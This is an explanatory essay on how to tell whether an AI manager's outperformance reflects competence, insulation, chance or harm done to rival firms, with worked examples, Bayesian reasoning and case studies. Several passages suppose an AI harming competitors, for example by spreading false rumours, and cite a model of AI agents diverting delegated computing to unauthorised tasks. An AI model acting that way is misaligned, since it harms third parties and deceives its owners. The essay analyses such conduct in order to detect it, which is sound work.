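# When an AI's own sphere thrives while everything else fails: telling competence from insulation and from harm done elsewhere

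## What could explain one sphere thriving while the rest fail?

AI systems have started to do the work of managers, such as setting prices, ordering stock, buying advertising and deciding what a business should sell. In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI was planning to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, with the aim of doubling its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Anyone who hands over such authority will later want to know how well the AI used it, and the usual way to find out is to compare its firm with similar ones. Those firms face similar customers and the same bad years, so an AI whose firm does well while the others do badly looks like a good manager.

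Suppose ten firms start the year at the same level, and by the end the one an AI manages has grown a little while the other nine have shrunk steeply. The AI may have managed better than whoever ran the other nine. Its firm may have had some protection from whatever struck them, which either predates the AI or is the AI's own work. The AI may have done something that hurt the other nine. Or its firm may have been lucky. Any of these would produce the same results, but they call for quite different decisions about the AI.

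### Terms

An AI's *sphere* is the firm, region, portfolio or service whose results it is responsible for. *Differential success* is the gap between that sphere's results and those of comparable spheres over the same period. An observer can read this gap directly from the chart as the distance between the top line and the rest.

The remaining questions depend on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different and everything else could respond. *Causal policy ranking* (2021), a paper on judging the decisions of AI systems, traces the link between causes and counterfactuals to David Hume in 1739 and its formal version to David Lewis in 1973. Roughly, A caused B if A came first and B would not have happened without A. Here, A is the AI being in charge. A firm without the AI would still need someone or something to run it, so the comparison needs a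 *reference manager*, which is the ordinary manager or fixed policy that replaces the AI, either hypothetically or in practice.

*Private gain* is the sphere's result under the AI minus its result under the reference manager. The *external effect* is the change in everyone else's results when the AI replaces the reference manager, and it may be positive or negative. The *system effect* is the private gain plus the external effects on every other party the analyst counts. An analyst who counts only rival firms will miss a loss that falls on customers or suppliers. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measures all three in a simulated market.

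Judging an agent by replacing it has a longer history in the training of AI systems that work in groups and share one reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the standard method, which credits an agent with the difference between the reward the group received and the reward it would have received had that agent taken some default action instead. The paper also warns that the choice of default can be problematic. One way around the problem is to average over what the agent tends to do. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions. These are different reference managers, and they can give the same agent different amounts of credit. The method also holds the other agents' actions fixed. That is convenient in training but wrong for a market, where rivals who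 see a price cut will respond to it, and part of the AI's effect on them comes through their responses.

### Five explanations

Competence means that the AI makes better decisions than the reference manager would have made, of a kind that would help in ordinary years as well as bad ones. For example, it might waste less stock or set prices closer to what customers are willing to pay.

Inherited insulation means that the sphere was already protected from the shock before the AI arrived. Suppose a company's founder signed a ten-year supply contract at a fixed price, while its nine competitors buy on the open market. When the market price triples, the company still pays the old price because of a contract the AI had no part in.

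Built insulation is protection that the AI itself created, perhaps by buying insurance or holding more cash. This is arguably a form of competence when the AI had good grounds to expect the shock. The two are still worth separating, because the value of insulation depends on the shock arriving. For example, an AI that hoards cash every year will look very competent in the one year when everyone else runs out.

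The easiest way to protect a sphere is to do very little, and a recent test with real money shows how good that can look. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three AI models each started five businesses and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in starting capital and ran for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales, having spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the test's 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Astra's private gain is $114 per business if Claude is the reference manager, but minus $89 if the reference manager leaves the $1,000 in the bank. Astra's first place also doesn't establish that it had good judgement. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利*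 (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news item on the test, relays Andon Labs' view that Astra's preference for doing nothing came more from pessimism than from data.

Harm elsewhere means that the AI's own actions lowered the other spheres' results. It might corner a supply they all need, or spread a false rumour about them. The AI's owner may never notice, because the damage appears in other people's accounts. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a similar problem. Firms in the model delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task. The more they divert in total, the likelier a loss that hits every firm. Each owner treats the probability of that loss as given, and each firm is so small that replacing its AI alone would not change it, even though the AIs jointly determine it. Many AIs of the same kind can therefore do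 serious harm together even if the external effect of any one of them is zero.

Chance here means a result that neither the manager nor any standing protection explains. Research on chief executives usually defines luck more broadly. Mario Daniele Amore and Sebastian Schwenen, summarising their work on VoxEU, count as luck any change in a firm's market value unrelated to the chief executive's operational or strategic measures, such as a move in oil prices. That definition would include much inherited insulation. The narrower one is more useful here because insulation and chance behave differently over time. The ten-year contract will also protect the firm from next year's price rise, while a stray large order probably will not come again. *The Good, the Bad and the Lucky* (Daines, Nair and Kornhauser, 2004) looks for skill in the tendency of good results to continue. Continued success is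 evidence against chance, but not against inherited insulation, which can last for years.

### A worked example

In this invented example, ten spheres each start the year at 100. By the end, the AI's sphere is at 110 and the other nine are each at 60, so differential success is 50. The observer sees these same figures in every row of the table. The rows differ only in what would have happened under the reference manager.

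| Explanation | AI's sphere under the reference manager | Each other sphere under the reference manager | Private gain | External effect, all nine | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 60 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Inherited insulation | 110 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Built insulation | 60 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Harm elsewhere | 95 | 95 | 15 | −315 | −300 |

In the harm row, all ten spheres would have scored 95 under the reference manager, a slightly poor year for everybody. The AI raised its own sphere from 95 to 110, a gain of 15, but pushed each of the other nine from 95 down to 60, a loss of 35 each and 315 in total. The system effect is 15 minus 315, or minus 300. Most of the gap on the chart comes from the decline of the other nine spheres rather than from the AI's improvement of its own.

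A simple identity connects the chart to the table:

differential success = gap under the reference manager + private gain − average external effect per other sphere

This is 0 + 50 − 0 for competence, 50 + 0 − 0 for inherited insulation, and 0 + 15 − (−35) for harm, where subtracting the negative external effect adds 35 to the gap. The observer knows that the total is 50 but doesn't know any of the three terms.

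Chance has no row because it can produce the same figures as two of the other explanations. If a windfall would have reached the sphere whoever ran it, the figures match those for inherited insulation. If the AI took a gamble that the reference manager would have declined, and the gamble succeeded, that year's figures match those for competence, 110 against 60. The average result would be 60, and the private gain would shrink to nothing, only if the gamble were repeated many times.

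More than one explanation can also apply at once. Suppose the AI's sphere would have ended at 90 under the reference manager, because of an old contract, and the others at 80. Then 10 points of the gap are inherited, 20 are private gain and 20 come from harm to the others. The chart is the same as before, and the system effect is minus 160.

Real cases are often mixed in this way, and government responses to the 2008 food crisis are a well-measured example. As world prices climbed, many countries cut import tariffs or restricted exports to keep food cheap at home. Anderson, Ivanic and Martin (2013), in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation and Poverty*, estimate that these measures together raised the world price of rice by 54 percent. The countries that insulated most in effect shifted price rises onto those that insulated less. International rice prices rose by 117 percent between 2006 and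 2008, while domestic prices rose by only 35 percent in China and 25 percent in Bangladesh, so both countries look well protected. If no country had insulated, however, rice would have cost less than 4 percent more than it did in China, and 18.5 percent less than it did in Bangladesh. Bangladesh ended up worse off despite its own insulation because other countries insulated more. These estimates come from a deliberately simple model, with one uniform product and the same responsiveness of demand everywhere, but changing the assumption about supply barely changes the estimate for world rice prices. In a later version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues conclude that insulation reduced poverty much less than it appeared to, and may on balance have increased it slightly.

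### Two tests

The table suggests replacing the AI with the reference manager, letting everyone respond, and seeing what changes. If the AI's sphere still reaches 110, the AI didn't cause its success. If the other nine spheres recover to 95, the AI caused most of their losses.

The experiment cannot separate competence from built insulation. Those two rows of the table are identical because a reference manager would have had neither the AI's skill nor its stockpile, so the sphere drops to 60 in both cases when the AI is removed. Telling them apart requires removing the shock too, by looking at a calm year or simulating one. If the AI's advantage remains without the shock, it is at least partly due to skill, and if it disappears, it came from protection. Again with invented numbers, suppose a reference manager would take the sphere to 100 in a calm year. The competent AI would take it to 120,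 while the merely insulated AI would also reach only 100.

Psychologists drew a similar distinction in research on social support and health. People with more support tend to be healthier, and Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, asked whether support helps all the time (a "main effect") or mainly protects people under stress ("buffering"). Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing people with and without support at both low and high levels of stress. Cohen and Wills found evidence for both. Belonging to a large social network was associated with better health generally, while believing that the right kind of help was available mattered mainly under stress. By this standard, the competent AI in the example shows both effects, since its advantage is 20 in the calm year and 50 in the crisis.

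Removing the shock has its own limits as a test. An AI that is especially good at handling emergencies will show nothing special in a calm year. Insulation also usually lowers performance somewhat, so an insulated sphere should score a little below 100, rather than exactly 100 as in the example. A calm year does help reveal harm, though. In the harm row, the outside shock accounts for only 5 of the 40 points that each of the other nine spheres lost. If the two losses simply add, each of the nine would still fall by 35 points without the shock.

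### Why the answer matters

Competence is a reason to extend the AI's remit, because the skill that took one sphere from 60 to 110 may well help the other nine. Inherited insulation is no reason to extend or shrink it, because the AI would not take the old contract with it to another sphere. Built insulation is a weaker reason than competence to extend the remit. It is worth having wherever the shock might return, but the rice market shows that protection that works for one party can fail when everyone adopts it.

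Boards already reward human managers for luck. Mao, in *Lucky CEOs Are Bad Luck for Companies*, describes Amore and Schwenen's finding that firms that hire chief executives with lucky records pay them more, and that the firms' results then decline. A copy of an AI model is far easier to hire than a chief executive, so many firms could make the same mistake at once.

Harm to other spheres is a reason to withdraw the AI's remit, however good its own sphere's results, but the AI's owner may not see it that way. In the example, the owner is 15 better off with the AI than without it, and the 315 in harm appears in the other nine spheres' accounts. An owner who applies the replacement test only to private gain will therefore keep the AI, though anyone responsible for all ten spheres would remove it.

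## How much does the pattern prove by itself?

Competence, insulation, harm and chance can each leave one AI's sphere thriving while the others fail, as the ten-sphere example showed. But they differ in how often they produce that pattern and in how plausible they were before anyone saw the results. Bayes' rule combines these two factors into an estimate of how probable each explanation is now.

### Weighing four explanations

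The *prior* is the probability an analyst gives an explanation before seeing the pattern. The *likelihood* is the probability that the pattern would appear if the explanation were true. The analyst multiplies each explanation's prior by its likelihood, then scales the products to add up to 1. Each result is a *posterior*, the probability of that explanation after seeing the pattern.

The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 AI-managed spheres and assume, for simplicity, that exactly one explanation applies to each. "Chance" covers spheres with nothing unusual about them, which show the pattern only by luck.

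| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Spheres in 1,000 | Of these, spheres showing the pattern | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.30 | 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 0.29 |
| Insulation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 0.58 |
| Harm | 0.02 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Chance | 0.38 | 0.01 | 380 | 3.8 | 0.04 |

The pattern is most likely to appear if the AI is doing harm, because an AI that damages all its rivals will often produce it. It is less likely to appear if the AI is competent, because good management usually produces a lead over healthy rivals and only occasionally over collapsing ones.

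About 104 of the 1,000 spheres show the pattern, and 10 of those are cases of harm. The pattern therefore raises the probability of harm almost fivefold, from 2 percent to just under 10 percent, and harm is still unlikely. The same calculation is often easier in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds on harm are 1 to 49. The pattern is about 5.2 times as probable under harm as under the other three explanations taken together. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 9.

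The probability of competence falls only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. The pattern is ten times as probable under competence as under chance but only half as probable as under insulation, and these two effects roughly cancel. The chart therefore gives an owner good reason to rule out chance, but almost none to become more confident in the AI's skill.

The posterior probability of harm depends heavily on the prior. If the priors for the other three explanations stay in the same proportions, a prior of 0.1 percent for harm gives a posterior of 0.5 percent, a prior of 10 percent gives 37 percent, and harm becomes more likely than not once the prior passes about 16 percent. Two people can therefore agree on everything in the chart and still reasonably disagree about harm. Some of that disagreement should be about the AI's incentives, since an AI rewarded for outranking its rivals deserves a higher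 prior.

An unlikely explanation can still be a reason to investigate the AI, though not to conclude that it did harm. In the earlier example, harm left the ten spheres a net 300 points worse off, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 300 points outweighs a three-in-ten chance of gaining 50.

In the table, a sphere that shows the pattern has a 4 percent chance of being ordinary, and the chance can be much higher. People often ignore the prior and may conclude that the chance is 1 percent, because an ordinary sphere has a 1 percent chance of showing the pattern. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, illustrates it with a medical test that detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and gives a false positive for 1 percent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000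 has the disease, then among a million people, 900 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being ill.

### One winner among many

Suppose that 200 AIs each run an ordinary sphere, with no special skill or protection, and that each has a 1 percent chance of a spectacular year. If the spheres' luck is independent, the chance that at least one AI has such a year is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). That AI's owner can truthfully say that its result had only a 1 percent chance of happening. But if people hear about an AI only because it had a spectacular year, they should expect to hear of such a result in most years.

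One remedy is to study all the spheres instead of only the most successful one. Luck alone should produce about two spectacular results among 200 ordinary spheres. If there were twenty, we would know that something else was at work in most of them, but not in which ones.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested whether luck could explain the differences in returns among 3,156 American mutual funds whose managers pick shares. Using data from 1984 to 2006, they estimated each fund's *alpha*, the average return beyond what a passive portfolio with similar exposures would have earned. To simulate a world without exceptional managers, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that its true alpha was zero, and drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, to make a new history. They did this 10,000 times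 and compared the spread of simulated results with the real spread. As the economist John Cochrane explains in his notes on the paper, if funds' average returns differ by more than luck can account for, some skill must exist.

After costs, the real funds mostly did worse than the simulated ones, whose managers all had just enough skill to cover their costs. About 30 percent of the real funds had positive alphas, but Fama and French conclude that most of these were "just lucky". Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percent a year for as long as they were in the sample, yet the fund at that rank scored higher in about 90 percent of the simulations. Only about the top 3 percent of real funds did as well as the simulated ones, and even there the data were not enough to distinguish skilled managers from lucky ones.

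Before expenses, the funds' returns showed evidence of both good and bad managers. Fama and French estimate that true alpha varies across funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year, while the typical error in measuring one fund's alpha is about 3.4 percent. If luck and skill both follow a bell curve, a typical fund that beat its benchmark by 5 points a year had, on average, only about 0.6 points of real skill. The average fund had more than nine years of monthly returns, a much longer record than that of an AI with one good year.

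The simulations also show why it matters that spheres share shocks. Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, so funds that rose and fell together in reality also did so in the simulation. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues had mostly simulated funds separately and found much stronger evidence of skill. In more than 99 percent of its runs, the simulated 95th percentile was below the real one. When Fama and French reran that study's period with shared months, that share dropped to 82 percent, and to 68 percent under their own rules for including funds. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British funds. Before fees, 95 percent of managers failed to beat luck by one method and all failed by the other. The methods remain open to question, and a later re-examination, *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, reports findings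 that affect how to read the many studies using either one.

Funds differ from most firms because active investors as a group cannot beat the market before costs. As Fama and French point out, one investor's gain over the market therefore comes dollar for dollar from other active investors. So an AI that picks shares with real skill will lower other active investors' returns even without any misconduct.

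### The case of Lucia de Berk

Dutch courts convicted Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, of murder largely because patients kept dying or needing resuscitation while she was on duty. Colleagues at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague had gossiped for months about her troubled childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital announced that the death was completely unexpected. Officials then searched the records and picked out eight earlier deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious. Investigators also looked at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked on two wards. Police arrested her in December 2001.

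The court consulted Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, as its statistician. He worked from these figures, as given by Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*:

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
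| Incidents on de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift, whoever was working, and that incidents were independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall on de Berk's 142 shifts, out of 1,029, is about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the same coincidence could have happened to any of them. He also calculated a probability for each of the two Red Cross wards, without this correction, and multiplied the three results to get 1 in 342 million. He told the court that this figure alone did not make her guilty.

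In March 2003 the court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. The evidence included suspicious substances that toxicologists had found in two patients, and a mention of a "compulsion" in her diary on a day when a patient died. But the court also relied on Elffers, ruling it "highly probable that there is a connection" between her presence and the incidents.

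His final step, multiplying the probabilities, was a plain error. In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out that this penalises anyone who works in many places. A nurse with an average record on each of 100 wards would have a probability of about one half on each, and the product would be extremely small.

The correction by 27 was a half-hearted attempt to deal with selection. The incidents at the children's hospital had made de Berk a suspect, and Elffers then used the same incidents to test the suspicion. The choice to correct for 27 nurses on one ward, rather than for every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands, has no basis in the data. Meester and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the children's hospital. For the two Red Cross wards, with a corrected count of her shifts, they find a 0.022 probability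 of getting a result at least as extreme by chance. They admit that this "still leaves one uneasy".

Shifts and nurses also differ. Deaths vary with the time of day, patients vary with the season, and some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, which leads to more recorded incidents. Gill and colleagues let each nurse have her own underlying rate of incidents. Using Elffers' own data, their model gives an innocent nurse with de Berk's number of shifts a 1 in 49 chance of 14 or more incidents. That can't be taken as the true figure either, because the model assumes very large differences between nurses that nobody had measured. In two out of three pairs, one nurse would have at least twice the other's rate. But Elffers' assumptions, applied to the same combined figures, give about 1 in 3.8 million, so a plausible change of assumption made the coincidence nearly 80,000 times more likely.

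The data were also poor. Investigators had no formal definition of an incident, relied partly on the memories of people who knew whom they suspected, and discarded some incidents outside de Berk's shifts. Just four forgotten incidents on other nurses' shifts at the children's hospital would change the figure from 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 30,000. The apparent surge in incidents was doubtful too. The ward had recorded none the year before, but more than eight the year before that, when it had a different name. The hospital's director had not told the investigators this.

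Some of the excess may have come from de Berk's competence. Green and colleagues note that a conscientious nurse checks patients more often, so she finds more emergencies, and arrives early and leaves late, so more of them happen during her hours. De Berk's managers rated her highly and gave her harder tasks. The rise in deaths coincided with this promotion and with a decision to move babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward.

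An appeal court convicted her again in June 2004, this time of seven murders and three attempted murders. Its judgment left out the statistics but still relied on improbability. The court required convincing proof of only one or two murders and treated the others as proven because it found so many incidents on her shifts "very improbable". The Supreme Court also let the conviction stand. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) later argued that the courts had probably got the case wrong.

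The philosopher Ton Derksen and his sister Metta de Noo, a doctor, were the first to contest the courts' reasoning, and statisticians joined them. Dutch law required a new fact to reopen the case, and medical evidence eventually provided one. De Berk left prison in 2008, after more than six years, and a court acquitted her of all the murders in April 2010. Richard Gill is an author of both statistical papers and the Royal Statistical Society's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the acquittal rested on a retrial with new medical evidence.

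Bayes' rule would not have settled the case either. The econometrician Aart de Vos tried it, starting from a 1 in 100,000 chance that she was a murderer. He multiplied by 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for the toxicology and 5 for the diary, then halved the result because she had never confessed. This gave odds of almost 9 to 1 on guilt, or a 10 percent chance that she was innocent. Meester and colleagues object that he had to conjure these numbers "out of thin air". If he had started from one in a million, the odds would have slightly favoured innocence. Unlike the figure of 1 in 342 million, his calculation at least shows the assumption on which the answer depends.

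### What the Royal Statistical Society recommends

Green and colleagues, who wrote their report because of cases like this one, accept that clusters of deaths can be valuable evidence. The English doctor Harold Shipman, who was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, first drew attention because so many of his patients died, and statistical monitoring might have exposed him years earlier. But the case against him also included altered wills, falsified records and lethal doses of sedatives. Murderers in medicine are so rare that a cluster of deaths may still be a coincidence, even if it is a million times as likely to occur when there is a murderer as when there isn't.

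Several of their eight recommendations concern how investigators gather evidence. A panel independent of both the suspect and the employer should guide the investigation, because managers may prefer to blame one nurse than their own staffing decisions. Investigators should identify other possible causes and measure their effects before blaming anyone. Experts should work "blind", without information they don't need. For instance, a pathologist deciding whether a death is suspicious should not know whether the suspect was on duty.

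An invented example in the report shows how much blinding can matter. Just after an innocent nurse joins a ward, deaths there rise from 100 to 200 a year because the patients are sicker. If experts class 10 percent of deaths as suspicious in both years, suspicious deaths double, from 10 to 20. If knowing about the nurse leads them to class 5 percent as suspicious before her arrival and 15 percent after it, the count rises from 5 to 30, and her arrival appears to have caused a sixfold increase.

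The remaining recommendations are mainly for the courts. All parties should consult professional statisticians and call only qualified ones as experts. Those experts should report the size of an effect as well as its statistical significance, and explain that a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work. When an investigation has been poor, courts should hear from independent statisticians and, where bias is a concern, from experts on bias. The legal and statistical professions should also train together.

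Most of this carries over to an AI whose rivals have failed. The people who judge why each rival failed should not know which ones dealt with the AI's firm, and neither the AI's owner nor its developer should choose the list of possible causes. The same caution applies when the owner is deciding whether to promote the AI. If "this could not be a coincidence" doesn't prove that the AI ruined its rivals, it doesn't prove that the AI is a brilliant manager either.

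Further evidence can change these probabilities a lot, in either direction. In the invented case at the start, suppose investigators find purchase records that are 20 times as probable if the AI harmed its rivals as if it did not. The probability of harm rises from just under 10 percent to 68 percent. Suppose instead that they search for traces of harm and find none. If the search would find traces four times out of five when the AI had done harm, and never otherwise, the probability falls to about 2 percent, where it was before anyone saw the chart. A strong result in a calm year, if it were five times as probable under competence as under the other explanations, would raise the probability of competence from 29 percent to 67 percent.

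## What would another manager have achieved, and can the other spheres show it?

Calculating an AI's private gain requires its own result and the reference manager's. The accounts show the AI's result, but outside a simulator nobody can rerun the same year under the reference manager. An analyst has to estimate that manager's result, usually from how other spheres fared over the same period. Economists have used such estimates to measure what national leaders and factory management contribute. The estimates become unreliable if the AI has affected the other spheres.

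### Two ways to estimate the missing result

Suppose an AI takes over one shop in a chain. The shop's weekly sales averaged 120 in the year before the takeover and 130 in the year after. The chain's other shops averaged 100 before and 95 after. The AI's shop is now 35 ahead of the others' average, but it was already 20 ahead under its old manager. Its own sales rose by only 10, but the others' average fell by 5 over the same period.

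*Difference-in-differences* allows for both the old lead and the bad year. The analyst takes the change in the AI's shop and subtracts the average change in the others:

(130 − 120) − (95 − 100) = 10 + 5 = 15

In effect, the analyst estimates that the shop would have fallen from 120 to 115 under its old manager, losing 5 like the rest. This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the AI, its shop and the others would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels.

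Analysts usually check this assumption by looking at whether the shops moved together in earlier years. That check can miss inherited insulation. While the market price stays close to the contract price, the company with the ten-year fixed-price contract rises and falls with its competitors, so their trends look parallel. If the market price then triples, their results diverge. If an AI took over the company shortly before, analysts using difference-in-differences would attribute the whole gap to the AI. The earlier years would reveal the problem only if they included a similar price shock.

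*Synthetic control* is useful when no single sphere, and no simple average of spheres, resembles the AI's. The analyst looks for a weighted mix of other spheres that reproduces the AI's sphere in the years before the AI arrived, then sees what happened to the same mix afterwards. Here is an invented example with two comparison spheres, in which the AI takes over at the start of year 4:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
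|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's sphere | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Sphere B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Sphere C | 65 | 75 | 100 | 65 |
| Mix of 60% B and 40% C | 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

The mix matches the AI's sphere exactly for three years and ends the fourth at 80, so the estimated private gain is 30. A computer searches for the weights, which normally cannot be negative and must add up to 1. This assumes that a mix that tracked the sphere in the past would have kept tracking it. A long and eventful history makes the assumption more believable, because a mix that followed the sphere through earlier shocks probably shares some of the sphere's protection. With three quiet years and fifty candidate spheres, a good fit is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

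Analysts judge whether a gap of 30 is unusual by running the same procedure on each comparison sphere, as if the AI had managed it. With nine comparison spheres, the AI's gap would be the largest of the ten by luck alone one time in ten. Even this modest evidence disappears if people picked out the AI because its sphere came first, since one of the ten had to come first.

### Leaders who died in office

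Both methods can mislead if the manager changed for a reason connected with the results. Owners tend to replace managers after a bad year, and a better year often follows a bad one whoever is in charge. An AI brought in at the bottom of a slump will probably look good. The ideal evidence would come from managers who left for reasons unrelated to performance.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found such moments in the deaths of national leaders. Of the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken set aside the 28 assassinations, which might have had economic causes, and kept deaths from illness or accident. For 57 of these they had enough data to compare economic growth in the five years before and after the death, leaving out the year of the death. They also adjusted for good and bad years worldwide, using all 130 countries.

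A successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, so they did not expect growth to move in any particular direction. On average it barely changed, falling by 0.1 percentage points a year. The test was whether the changes, up or down, were larger than usual. Jones and Olken calculated a ratio, J, of the variation in growth changes around leaders' deaths to the variation that ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.31. They converted this into an effect size with a formula that, in simplified form, is:

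θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / (T × (1 − ρ))

Here θ is the change in annual growth when leader quality rises by one standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth (6 percentage points), T is the five years on each side of the death, and ρ is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, ρ is zero and θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, a very large effect for one person to have on a national economy.

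The statistical evidence is moderately strong. If leaders didn't matter, a J this high would occur about 6 percent of the time. A second test, which ranked each change against others in the same country's history, gave about 2 percent. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. Growth also did not predict when leaders would die. Both results support the claim that the timing of the deaths was effectively random.

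The effect came from autocrats. Among 29 of them, a difference of one standard deviation in quality changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The evidence was particularly strong for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. With groups this small, the tests could easily miss a moderate effect among democrats. Still, the pattern fits the idea that managers' quality matters more when fewer people can overrule them. By the same reasoning, an AI that needs approval for every large decision may find little private gain, however capable it is.

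The method cannot show which individual leaders were good. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, but Jones and Olken acknowledge that any single case like this may be a coincidence. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution and found that few were statistically significant. An owner judging one AI has even less evidence, with only one sphere and perhaps one change of manager. The comparison also covers only the leader's own country, so a leader who enriched it by harming its neighbours would count as a good one.

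### A randomised trial of management

Researchers can also assign better management at random. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, did this with large textile firms around Mumbai. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the trial began in 2008 with 17 firms, which owned 28 plants and averaged about 270 employees each. Many of the factory floors were dirty and disorganised, and 19 percent of the workforce was occupied with checking and mending faulty cloth.

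Consultants first spent about 15 days over a month at each plant, diagnosing its problems and recommending changes. For four more months, they spent about 15 days a month per plant helping 11 randomly chosen firms introduce some of 38 standard practices. These included tidying the floor, recording defects every day and paying workers for performance. The remaining six firms received only the diagnosis and, later, the same light follow-up advice as the other 11.

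Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. J-PAL reports that output rose by 9.4 percent and that the researchers estimated the profit gain at about $325,000 per plant per year. Within three years the treated firms had also opened more plants than the others.

Randomisation rules out the possibility that firms with good prospects sought out the consultants. With only 17 firms, however, the two groups could still have differed somewhat at the start by chance. The comparison plants also received the diagnosis, so the reference manager here is fairly well informed. The trial changed how existing managers worked without replacing anyone. It is still good evidence that management can cause a large difference between similar firms, which makes competence a serious explanation when an AI's firm pulls ahead.

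The trial would have overstated the benefit if the treated firms had taken customers from the six comparison firms. That was probably a minor problem, because textiles are India's largest manufacturing industry and any lost sales would have been spread across many firms, most of them outside the trial. Bloom and colleagues also concluded that competition had not been strong enough to drive badly managed firms out of business. If an AI ran one firm in a market of ten, its gains would be more likely to come from the firms it was being compared with.

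### When the AI changes the comparison

*Interference* occurs when what is done to one unit changes the outcomes of the units it is compared with. Vaccination is the standard example. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect classmates, so unvaccinated children in the same school do better than they would have if no one had been vaccinated. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that researchers in other fields generally assume no interference, and that infectious disease usually breaks this assumption.

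The consequence for an AI follows from the definitions. Let A₁ be the result of the AI's sphere under the AI and A₀ its result under the reference manager. Let C₁ and C₀ be the comparison spheres' average results in the same two cases. The analyst observes A₁, C₁ and the starting levels. Difference-in-differences gives:

(A₁ − A's starting level) − (C₁ − C's starting level)

Parallel trends means that A₀ minus A's starting level equals C₀ minus C's starting level. Subtracting the first of these from the first bracket and the second from the second bracket therefore changes nothing, and leaves:

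(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

In words, **the estimated effect equals private gain minus the average external effect on the comparison units**. Assuming parallel trends removes one term from the identity given with the ten-sphere example, the gap that would have existed under the reference manager. The estimate still combines the other two terms and does not separate them.

In that example the AI's sphere rises by 10 and the others fall by 40, so difference-in-differences gives 10 − (−40), or 50, whichever explanation is true:

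| Explanation | True private gain | Estimate | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 50 | 50 | None |
| Inherited insulation | 0 | 50 | Trends were not parallel |
| Built insulation | 50 | 50 | None |
| Harm elsewhere | 15 | 50 | The AI lowered the comparison by 35 |

In the harm row, only 15 of the 50 points are real gain. The remaining 35 are damage to the other spheres, which the method counts as skill. Even an AI that ran its own sphere badly could get the same estimate of 50, if it lowered that sphere by 5 points and every other sphere by 55.

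Difference-in-differences can also underestimate the AI's effect. Suppose an AI raises its own sphere by 20 and, by sharing a better delivery route, raises each of the others by 10. The method gives 10, half the true effect on the AI's own sphere. An owner who pays for AI management according to this estimate would penalise helping the other spheres and reward sabotaging them.

More data of the same kind, such as more years or more precise accounts, would reduce random noise but wouldn't correct the error. The estimate would still converge on 50. Synthetic control has the same weakness and may be worse, because it gives the most weight to the spheres most like the AI's own. Those may well be its closest competitors, which have the most to lose from anything it does.

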